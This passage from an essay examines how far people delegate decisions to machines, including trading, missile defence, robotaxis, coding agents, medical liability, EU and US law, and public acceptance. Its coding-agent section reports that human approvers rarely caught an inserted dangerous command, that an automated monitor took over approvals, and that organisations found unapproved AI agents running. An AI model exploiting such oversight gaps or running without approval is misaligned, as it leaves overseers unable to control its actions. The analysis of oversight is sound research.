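Share trading fits the competition argument better. Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled most of its trading by hand. In its 2010 *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported that the exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies had fallen from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009. Electronic rivals took much of the business, and the exchange automated too, cutting the average time to fill a small order from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. But regulators had helped automated trading, because new rules protected only price quotes that traders could reach automatically.

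Trading firms also let software place individual orders, while people choose the strategies and set the limits on losses. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $440 million. The firm barely survived, but the industry did not go back to approving orders by hand, because a firm that did so would have missed nearly every price it wanted.

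In missile defence, a person may have no time to decide. If a missile flying at 700 metres per second comes into view 20 kilometres from a ship, the crew has less than 30 seconds to detect it, identify it and shoot it down. Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can select and fire at incoming targets by itself. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can stop it, but while it is on, the gun fires without needing their approval.

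Giving a person the final decision doesn't always help when time is so short. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and a US aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The United States kept using the Patriot. As with a defibrillator, the alternative to a fast machine was often no protection, so these weapons are poor evidence about decisions that can wait an hour.

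### Waymo

A driverless taxi has full authority over a narrow range of decisions. Waymo's cars choose their speed and path without a driver's approval, and in November 2026 they were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported that month that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is the company's own, but the reduction is far larger than the typical advantage of formulas over experts.

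Even so, people make nearly all driving decisions. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and all the miles in Waymo's analysis come to less than one ten-thousandth of that.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. It then stopped freeway driving in the other places where it operated on freeways, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

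Closed lanes and police roadblocks are broken-leg cases in driving, because a car that follows the usual pattern of the road will do the wrong thing. Waymo's low crash rate is an average over mostly ordinary driving, so it doesn't show whether the cars handle such cases safely. Waymo's cars also run essentially the same software, so when they kept entering construction zones, the regulator had reason to restrict the whole fleet. With human drivers, a state can suspend one bad driver's licence without restricting the others.

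Waymo kept its authority to drive on city streets, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the freeway restriction will last until the company corrects the problems. Rival taxi services can push Waymo to expand, but competition had little influence on the restriction because the state controls the permit.

### Letting agents act without asking

Coding agents provide an unusually detailed record of people handing over authority, because the software logs when users stop approving its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all these requests in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

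Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had shifted from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Experience may not explain the whole difference, because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had apparently come to approve each step out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each tester's session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked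 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful with code they own. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. But if the freight broker's approvers caught only 13.6% of serious errors instead of half, their work would be worth 41 cents per decision, well below the $1 it costs in wages.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though users could choose otherwise. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. A quarter of Claude Code sessions had already been starting with permission requests switched off, so the new default could mean more checking for those users. For everyone who had kept the old setting, approval of routine actions passed from a person to another AI system, and this happened faster than any lender or hospital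 could have changed practice for so many people.

People still make most of the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that, by Claude's own classification, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan. Users with more expertise in a task delegated more of the work. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's, perhaps because experts give fuller instructions and can check the result.

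Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans were visibly involved in 73% of the agents' actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where approving every step takes longest. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about agents in banks or hospitals.

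Time pressure can also loosen supervision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that time pressure, risk, trust and the importance of the task all affected how closely they oversaw agents. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a long run of approvals doesn't prove that a company's staff trust the agent.

### What firms still reserve

Figures on AI adoption don't measure how much authority firms have given AI. The World Economic Forum cites OECD data showing that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier. A firm whose staff use AI to draft emails counts the same in these figures as one whose AI agents pay invoices without approval.

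Respondents are much more cautious in surveys about autonomy. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% confined them to supervised or less important work (Fortune, 2025). No finance chiefs surveyed by PYMNTS Intelligence (2025) were ready to give agents substantial or full autonomy. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports that 11% of chief data officers considered agents ready for sensitive areas such as regulatory compliance and hiring.

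Stated policy may differ from practice. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a survey by the software marketplace G2, 77% of respondents said they required human approval for sensitive work. Yet Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature controls for agents, such as clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone. Many firms probably require approval without having worked out what the approver should check. These surveys also come largely from companies that sell software or advice, and the older ones predate large improvements in agents.

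In software, people reserve more specific actions for themselves. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. Its automated check is designed never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outsider, so users who want to do that must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. Both kinds of action are hard to undo.

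### Comparing the fields

The table lists decisions roughly in order of how much authority machines have, from least to most. The ratings are approximate. Hiring has two rows because employers treat screening and the final choice very differently.

| Decision | Rivalry | Volume | Speed of feedback | Who bears the loss | Reversible? | Professional control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | None | Moderate | Years | Prisoners, victims of new crimes | A refusal, at the next hearing | Strong: the board decides |
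| Final choice in hiring | Strong | Low | Months or years | Employer, rejected finalists | At a cost | Strong: managers decide |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Some | High | Hours to years | Mostly patients | Often not | Strong: doctors hold the licence |
| Screening job applicants | Strong | Very high | Almost none | Rejected applicants | Rarely | Weak |
| Writing code | Strong | Very high | Often minutes | The firm, its customers | Usually | Weak |
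| Approving mortgages | Strong | High | Years, but with good records | Mostly the loan's buyer | Rarely | Weak |
| Driving a robotaxi | A few rivals | High | Immediate for crashes | Passengers, other road users, the company | Not after a crash | None, but the state grants permits |
| Placing share orders | Intense | Very high | Seconds | Mostly the trading firm | Rarely | Weak |
| Missile defence | An enemy | Rare bursts | Seconds | The crew, anyone hit by mistake | No | Commanders choose the mode |

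Market competition doesn't predict well which decisions people hand to machines. Employers compete hard but leave the final choice to managers, while machines make decisions in missile defence, which has no market. Fast feedback isn't essential either, since machines decide on mortgages and a bad one can take years to fail. People have also given machines authority over some irreversible decisions, although they usually keep those for themselves when they have time.

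Professional control is the explanation that best fits these cases. Parole boards, hiring managers and doctors could keep a formula advisory by continuing to make the decisions themselves. Mortgage underwriters lacked that option because the companies buying the loans had agreed to accept the software's result. Floor traders couldn't stop customers from using electronic exchanges, and taxi drivers have no say over Waymo's permit. Competition seems to speed up a handover mainly when somebody can adopt the machine without the consent of the people it replaces.

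Nine rows are too few to prove this, especially since several were chosen for being cases where machines already decide. Professional control may also result partly from the factors in the other columns, because people defend their control over a decision more strongly when cases are few and mistakes are hard to trace.

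## Liability and the law

Doctors keep control of treatment partly because the law holds them responsible for it. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), US malpractice law generally holds the doctor liable for negligence even when an AI system contributed to the mistake, while the software's vendor has only limited liability. A doctor who disagrees with an AI therefore has to consider both which of them is more likely to be right and which choice would be easier to defend if it went wrong.

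### When the safest choice is the worse one

Courts judge medical negligence largely by what other competent doctors do. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 1,000 patients, and the AI is right about 600 of them and the doctor about the other 400. Every wrong choice harms the patient, and the doctor's own choice is always the customary treatment. Suppose also that 2% of patients harmed by customary treatment sue and win, compared with 5% of those harmed because the doctor departed from custom on the AI's advice.

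| Doctor's policy | Patients harmed | Lawsuits lost while custom is the standard | Lawsuits lost once using AI is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 400 | 20 | 8 |
| Always override it | 600 | 12 | 30 |

Under today's standard, following the AI would spare 200 patients, but overriding it would spare the doctor eight lost lawsuits.

The last column shows what happens once most doctors follow such systems and ignoring one departs from ordinary practice. The two rates then swap, so 5% of patients harmed by an override win a lawsuit, compared with 2% of those harmed when the doctor follows the AI. The AI is no more accurate than before, but following it is now the safest choice for the doctor, and it is also better for patients.

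The new standard can overshoot, though. Let a be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, f the chance of losing a lawsuit after following it causes harm, and o the chance after overriding it causes harm. Following is safer for the doctor when

a > f / (f + o).

Patients do better when the doctor follows the AI if its chance of being right, a, is above 50%. While custom is the legal standard, following the AI is legally safer for the doctor only if a is above 71%, so doctors have a reason to reject some good advice. Once following the AI becomes the standard, the threshold falls to 29%. If a doctor then knows about a broken leg that the AI has missed, the AI may be right in only 40% of such cases, but following it would still be legally safer. The doctor's interests match the patients' only if wrongly following the AI and wrongly rejecting it carry the same legal risk.

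A much better AI would overcome the current penalty without any change in the law. In Microsoft's simulated emergency cases, its diagnostic system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for doctors. If their mistakes were unrelated, the system would be right in about 82% of the cases where only one of them was, which is above the 71% threshold. The lawsuit rates here are invented, but liability should hold back a slightly better system far more than a much better one.

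### What jurors might do

In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the legal scholar Sara Gerke says the safest use of AI for now is to confirm a doctor's own judgement. She also expects that jurors may come to see following the AI as the reasonable choice, even when its advice departs from traditional care.

Experiments suggest this change may already have begun. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes a study in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Doctors who accepted advice to give non-standard treatment seemed safer from lawsuits than many people would expect. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* recommends that doctors follow AI unless they feel strongly that it is wrong.

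Overriding a correct AI seems to carry a greater risk of liability. In *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, Cheng and Shroff (2025) summarise an experiment in which 1,334 adults considered a radiologist who had missed a diagnosis. Participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI had caught the problem, and less if they were told what share of the AI's alarms were false. Presumably a radiologist who ignores a system with many false alarms looks less careless.

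These were hypothetical cases, without a full trial or expert witnesses, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results give hospitals a reason not to buy AI, since a correct warning that a radiologist ignored becomes evidence for the patient. In Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the radiologist Michael Bruno calls liability a potential barrier to investment. His team found that the way a clinic fits AI into a doctor's work affects how mock jurors see the doctor's liability, so hospitals have some control over this risk.

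Because courts look to customary practice, every doctor has a reason to wait for others to adopt AI first. But courts occasionally require a practice before it becomes customary. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test people that young. A similar ruling about AI could quickly change many doctors' behaviour.

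### Europe's right to a human decision

Malpractice law makes some decisions expensive to delegate, while other laws restrict delegation no matter how accurate the machine is. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is probably the best known. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

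In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to escape Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee press a button. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which supplied scores to banks that then made the loan decisions. The Court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that a score is itself an automated decision if clients give it a "determining role" in granting credit. The Court was in effect asking who had real authority. According to Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a bank employee's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the employee really deliberates. Signing a batch of Cigna's denials would presumably not count as deliberation.

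Regulators have since applied the ruling, but have stopped well short of banning automated decisions. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian who applied online to an energy supplier and received a confirmation, then a rejection about a minute later. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency involved from scoring the applicant for automated decisions without consent. But it accepted that the supplier's own automated decision was necessary for a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for explaining too little. The same month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for poorly explaining its automated credit card rejections.

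*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a case in which a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although the customer's credit score was good. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that customers refused in this way are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. The ruling makes unexplained scores riskier to use, but a company that can explain its system may still automate the decision.

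German courts disagree about how far the SCHUFA ruling goes. Reed Smith's *IT & Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) reports that Stuttgart's appeal court did not treat producing a credit score as an automated decision, because the company that receives the score decides on the contract. The court expressly departed from rulings in Dresden, which are now before Germany's highest civil court. In the meantime, Reed Smith advises companies to be able to show that a score is only one of several factors. This gives companies a reason to keep people involved in decisions, or at least to document that people were involved.

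Changes now before the EU's legislators would loosen Article 22 slightly. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, so the existing article still applied. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further, letting companies automate most significant decisions if they tell people and let them contest the result, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

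### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to select applicants and those that lenders use to score borrowers. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand the output, guard against over-relying on it, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

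The Act doesn't generally require a person to decide each case. An employer could let software reject applicants and still meet this duty if competent staff monitored the software and could intervene. This is closer to the audits and shut-offs that Narayanan and Kapoor favour than to having a person approve every decision.

The EU has also delayed the duty, which was due to start on 2 August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when technical standards were ready, but Parliament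 insisted on fixed dates. Forecasters should allow for similar delays, because a law may not affect companies until years after it passes.

### Only a person may say no

American states have chosen a narrower restriction for health insurance. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws in 2026 on how insurers use AI in coverage decisions, bringing the total to more than a dozen. The new laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law takes effect a year later. Since January 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that serve Medicare patients, have required a health professional to review decisions about medical necessity, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

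Most of these laws let AI do a great deal. Iowa allows it to carry out the first review of a request, but not to be the only basis for denying, delaying or downgrading care (National Law Review, *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws*, 2026). Texas is stricter and bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association. Licensing law may also be an obstacle, because some regulators think software that decides what is medically necessary could be practising medicine without a licence (Cooley, *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?*, 2025).

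The restrictions mostly apply to denials, so insurers can often let software approve care without review. Strict review rules may increase automatic approvals by making denials more expensive. Washington requires the reviewer to consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. If that takes ten minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, each denial costs $25, which is more than the insurer would save by refusing a $20 test. Cigna once paid many small claims for the same reason.

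The state laws are weaker where they require a reviewer but don't specify what the reviewer must read. They also don't cover everyone, because federal law largely keeps states from regulating plans that employers fund themselves. Washington State will collect useful evidence, because insurers there must report what share of their denials were made with the help of AI.

### The Loomis rule

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that nobody could challenge a score whose formula was secret and that using it meant judging an individual by the behaviour of a group.

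Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges can't use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing scores must also include a warning to judges about the scores' weaknesses, including the secrecy of the formula. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place, but the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

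Under *Loomis*, the score is formally only advice, and a more accurate score wouldn't change that, because the court was concerned with a defendant's right to an individual sentence. The ruling's effect on how much the score decides in practice is much less certain. A judge who relies entirely on the score can still cite the offence and the criminal record as reasons, and an appeal court would find it hard to detect this.

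### When someone else takes the blame

A vendor can remove much of a professional's legal risk by accepting it. The maker of IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, has said that it takes responsibility for the system's diagnoses, which makes sense because the clinic staff who take the photographs can't check the diagnoses. This works less well where a doctor can check the AI's advice. If the vendor pays whenever following the AI causes harm, but the doctor remains liable for overrides, the doctor's threshold in the earlier formula falls to zero, and following the AI becomes the legally safest choice even when it is obviously wrong.

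Courts can also hold vendors liable against their will. US discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and in July 2024 a federal judge let Derek Mobley proceed with his claim that Workday had acted as an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to its software their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. On this reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent, even if employers used them to sort applicants.

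A vendor's legal exposure would grow with its product's authority. Vendors could respond by testing their systems more carefully, or by requiring by contract that the customer's staff make every decision. The contract requirement is cheaper and would produce more people who review the AI's decisions in name only.

Europe is also extending liability to suppliers. A Munich court treated a search engine's AI-written summary as the search company's own content, according to the law firm Oppenhoff (2026). For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, new EU rules make suppliers liable for harm from defective software, even without proof of negligence. The rules cover injuries and damaged property, so they should help patients much more than rejected job applicants.

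Insurance can turn an unknown legal risk into an ordinary cost. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and some Lloyd's insurers began covering losses from faulty chatbots in 2025. Other insurers are pulling back, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

Both reactions are reasonable, because a new system's error rate is hard to estimate. If an AI makes a $1,500 mistake in one decision out of 500, the expected loss is $3 per decision. An insurer that can't rule out one mistake in 50 might have to charge ten times as much. A faulty update could also make thousands of customers file claims in the same week, whereas doctors' mistakes are spread out over time. Cover should become cheaper as insurers collect records of losses, but shared failures will remain a problem.

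Legislators can also decide in advance who is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and makes a company responsible instead. Manatt's *The Six AI Policy Issues From Q1 That Matter Most* (2026) lists two related themes in US state health legislation: the division of liability between developers and users, and programmes that exempt companies from some rules while they test AI. Utah's prescription pilots came from such a programme.

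### Do organisations wait until they can defend a decision?

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that companies record who acted on an AI's output, who could have overruled it and what happened next. They argue that a company with such records "can deploy fast, because it can defend every decision". If that is right, organisations should hand decisions to AI only as fast as they can defend them afterwards.

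Legal risk appears to affect how quickly institutions hand decisions to software. Freddie Mac could use evidence from old loans to defend the rules in its mortgage software. Hospitals have been cautious about handing over diagnosis because an injured patient may be able to sue and use the medical file as evidence.

Other organisations have handed over decisions much faster than they could have justified. Many employers that the ICO interviewed didn't realise that their software was probably making decisions, so they can't have prepared a defence. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found AI agents running that nobody had approved, though they treat it as rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned it. Rejected applicants rarely learn enough to complain, so employers seldom have to defend their decisions.

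Records can also hurt the company that keeps them, for example by showing in court that the radiologist ignored a correct warning. A company may also think a human signature is a good enough defence by itself. Fear of lawsuits would then lead it to keep the signature, but would do little to stop it from letting the software make the decision. The claim is therefore most accurate for decisions that injure identifiable people who can prove what went wrong.

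### A ceiling for some decisions and a delay for others

Liability mainly delays the handover of decisions to AI in medical treatment, lending and driving. Better evidence, insurance and vendors' promises reduce the legal risk of relying on a machine, and legislators can reassign the remaining risk. In medicine, the delay could end abruptly once ignoring AI looks negligent, which would give doctors a legal reason to defer to it too much. Liability now barely slows the use of AI to screen job applicants, although *Mobley v. Workday* could change that.

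The limit is likely to last longer in sentencing, where *Loomis* is based on what the state owes a defendant. Legal principle would have to change before a score could decide a prison term, however low its error rate. Insurance denials are somewhere in between, because legislatures could repeal their new laws but are still adding to them. Insurers will probably need a person's name on denials well into the 2030s, while software approves a growing share of claims without one.

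## Public acceptance and decisions taken back from machines

Even where the law allows a machine to decide, the people affected may refuse to accept the result. Some doubt that the machine is accurate. Others think it has no right to decide, however accurate it is, so a more accurate system does little to change their minds. For example, people would not let an opinion poll choose the government, even if it were good enough to predict the winner a week before the election.

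Many of the best-known experiments on how people react to algorithms concern only accuracy, so they are a poor guide to whether the public will let machines decide.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with about 2,400 people. In three, participants used application files to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw 10 or 15 predictions from a statistical model, along with the right answers. Everyone then chose to stake a bonus on either the model's next predictions or a person's, usually their own.

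The human predictions had 15 to 29% more error than the model's for students and 90 to 97% more for airline passengers, so everyone would have done better to bet on the model. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model beat the human, and even they mostly chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human make larger errors did little to discourage people from choosing the human.

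The model's forecasts for students missed by about 23 places in 100, so it was reasonable for anyone who had expected near-perfection to lose some confidence in it. But that did not justify switching to a forecaster with even larger errors.

Three years later the same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In the first experiment, 288 people predicted pupils' scores on a maths test and could use a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and on average they used less than half of the adjustment allowed. A later experiment found that people's willingness to use the model hardly depended on how much they could change its forecasts. An institution might therefore get staff to accept a default by allowing only small overrides.

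Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which they called algorithm appreciation, in contrast to algorithm aversion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but people moved about 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

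The two findings are largely consistent. Logg's participants didn't see the algorithm make mistakes before they used its advice. In the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform also trusted it more than the human forecaster. People apparently start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly when they see them make mistakes.

Acceptance also depends on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. Participants in 2015 were more willing to bet on an algorithm over a stranger's judgement than over their own, and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the field. Recruiters who fear for their status have another reason to resist them.

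### When people prefer the machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for the decision to be personal. If either condition failed, they preferred the human by 0.50 standard deviations. If one person rated the AI and another rated the human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time when both conditions held and about 36% of the time otherwise.

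People tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and to resist it in job interviews and medical diagnosis, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Greater accuracy can address only doubts about capability. A patient may agree that an AI system diagnoses better on average and still want a doctor, for fear that the system will miss what is unusual about their case.

Other reviews also find aversion to AI, but its size remains uncertain. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 76,142 participants and reports an average aversion of only 0.21 standard deviations among consumers. It describes this aversion as changing fast and often a product of how researchers study it. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies and found that using algorithms for personnel decisions reduced perceived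 fairness, trust and interest in working for the employer.

Opinion polls show that public acceptance of AI depends heavily on how much authority it is given. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 US adults about AI in hiring. They opposed letting AI review applications by 41% to 28%, and opposed letting it make the final hiring decision by 71% to 7%. ChatGPT was only weeks old, so these levels may have changed since. The gap between the two answers is probably more durable, and it matches what employers do.

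### The right to decide

People who object to a machine's authority often say that they want to be heard. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) explain in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people usually take "having your day in court" to mean putting their case to another human being. A hearing can improve accuracy, because the person may know something that isn't in the file, but it also matters to people who lose. Earlier research found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair.

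People also want reasons for decisions. A rejected loan applicant who is told only that their score was 580 can't find out that the lender recorded the wrong income, so they can't correct it. A more accurate model may make this problem worse if its decisions are harder to explain.

The demand to be judged as an individual is harder to assess. Eric Loomis complained that his risk score judged him by the behaviour of a group. Defenders of formulas can reply that experienced judges also generalise from past cases, though less consistently. That is a good answer about accuracy, but a judge can hear a fact that nobody thought to put on the form and decide that it matters, which a parole table can't do.

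Language models weaken this contrast because they can read a prisoner's letter, ask questions and write an explanation that refers to the answers. This won't convince people who think that only a person can show mercy or take responsibility, but for everyone else, experiments can partly answer whether a machine can treat people fairly.

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) studied how 4,250 participants judged three kinds of government decision. Decisions seemed fairer when they came with reasons, whether a human or a machine had made them, and reasons that addressed the individual case closed much of the gap in perceived fairness between the two. Chen and colleagues also found a gap in their robot-court experiments, but in some circumstances people considered a robot court no less fair than a human one. Many people's objections therefore seem to concern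 how machines currently treat them, which designers can change.

The most important result for a forecast comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 7,651 people rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm acting alone was less fair than a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and kept the final say, though among Black liberals it only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a bad system look legitimate.

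If this holds outside experiments, public opinion will do much more to keep humans signing off on decisions than to keep them in control of those decisions. Most people might be satisfied with a review as short as the 1.2 seconds a Cigna doctor spent on a claim. But the participants were judging other people's cases, and someone whose own claim is denied may care more about how long the reviewer spent on it.

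### Three decisions that governments took back

Governments have withdrawn some automated decisions after giving them real power over people. None of the three best-known cases involved a language model.

| Case | What the system decided | Scale | How long it ran | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades, England | Final school grades | About 280,000 grades below the teachers' assessments | Four days after results came out in August 2020 | The teacher's grade or the formula's, whichever was higher |
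| Robodebt, Australia | Whether people had been overpaid benefits, and by how much | More than 400,000 people | 2015 to 2019 | Proof of actual earnings, plus refunds |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Which claims officials checked | At least 26,000 parents wrongly treated in the wider scandal | 2013 to about 2019 | Officials dropped the risk model and began reassessing cases one by one |

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the exam regulator Ofqual ignored the teachers' grades. It used a formula to work out how many of each grade a school should get, based mainly on the school's results in earlier years, and assigned those grades in rank order. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never had a top grade in the subject was therefore unlikely to get one.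 About 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed.

The formula did keep national results close to those of earlier years. After the reversal, the share of A-level grades at A or A* was about 38%, compared with about 25% in 2019. The government gave up a consistent national standard because it couldn't defend individual grades to the pupils who received them. But pupils whose calculated grade was higher than the one their teacher had given kept the higher grade, and nobody protested against those grades. This fits an experiment with 929 people by the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer and co-authors, in which a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people thought an AI's decision was fair.

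Robodebt made a simpler error. Australia pays benefits according to income in each fortnight, but the scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000. Staff had previously checked such mismatches, but under Robodebt people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

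People could appeal, and some won. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government neither challenged these rulings nor applied them to anyone else, and the scheme continued for more than two years. It ended after the government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". An appeal that corrects only one case may make a bad rule look more acceptable without forcing anyone to change it.

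In the Dutch scandal, people held more of the authority. A risk model selected benefit claims for checks, partly by whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials then reviewed the claims without being told why the model had chosen them. Officials demanded a whole year's benefit back over small errors such as a missing signature, which left some families tens of thousands of euros in debt. They did so because they and the courts read the law strictly. The country's highest administrative court abandoned that reading in 2019, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Reassessing each family's case has taken years, partly because so many decisions needed human attention at once.

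These cases show that authority can return to people, but it returned at very different speeds. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' opinions, and had parents who vote. Robodebt letters reached poorer people one at a time, and many assumed the mistake was their own. The speed of a reversal may depend more on how quickly victims can find each other than on how badly the system treats them.

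The cases can't show how often automated decisions are reversed, because nobody keeps a list of those that agencies quietly dropped or that harmed people without causing a scandal. They also can't separate objections to a machine having the right to decide from objections to its mistakes, since all three systems made serious ones. The reversals were narrow, and tax and benefit agencies in both Australia and the Netherlands still use automated processing on a huge scale.

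### Machines that people agree to

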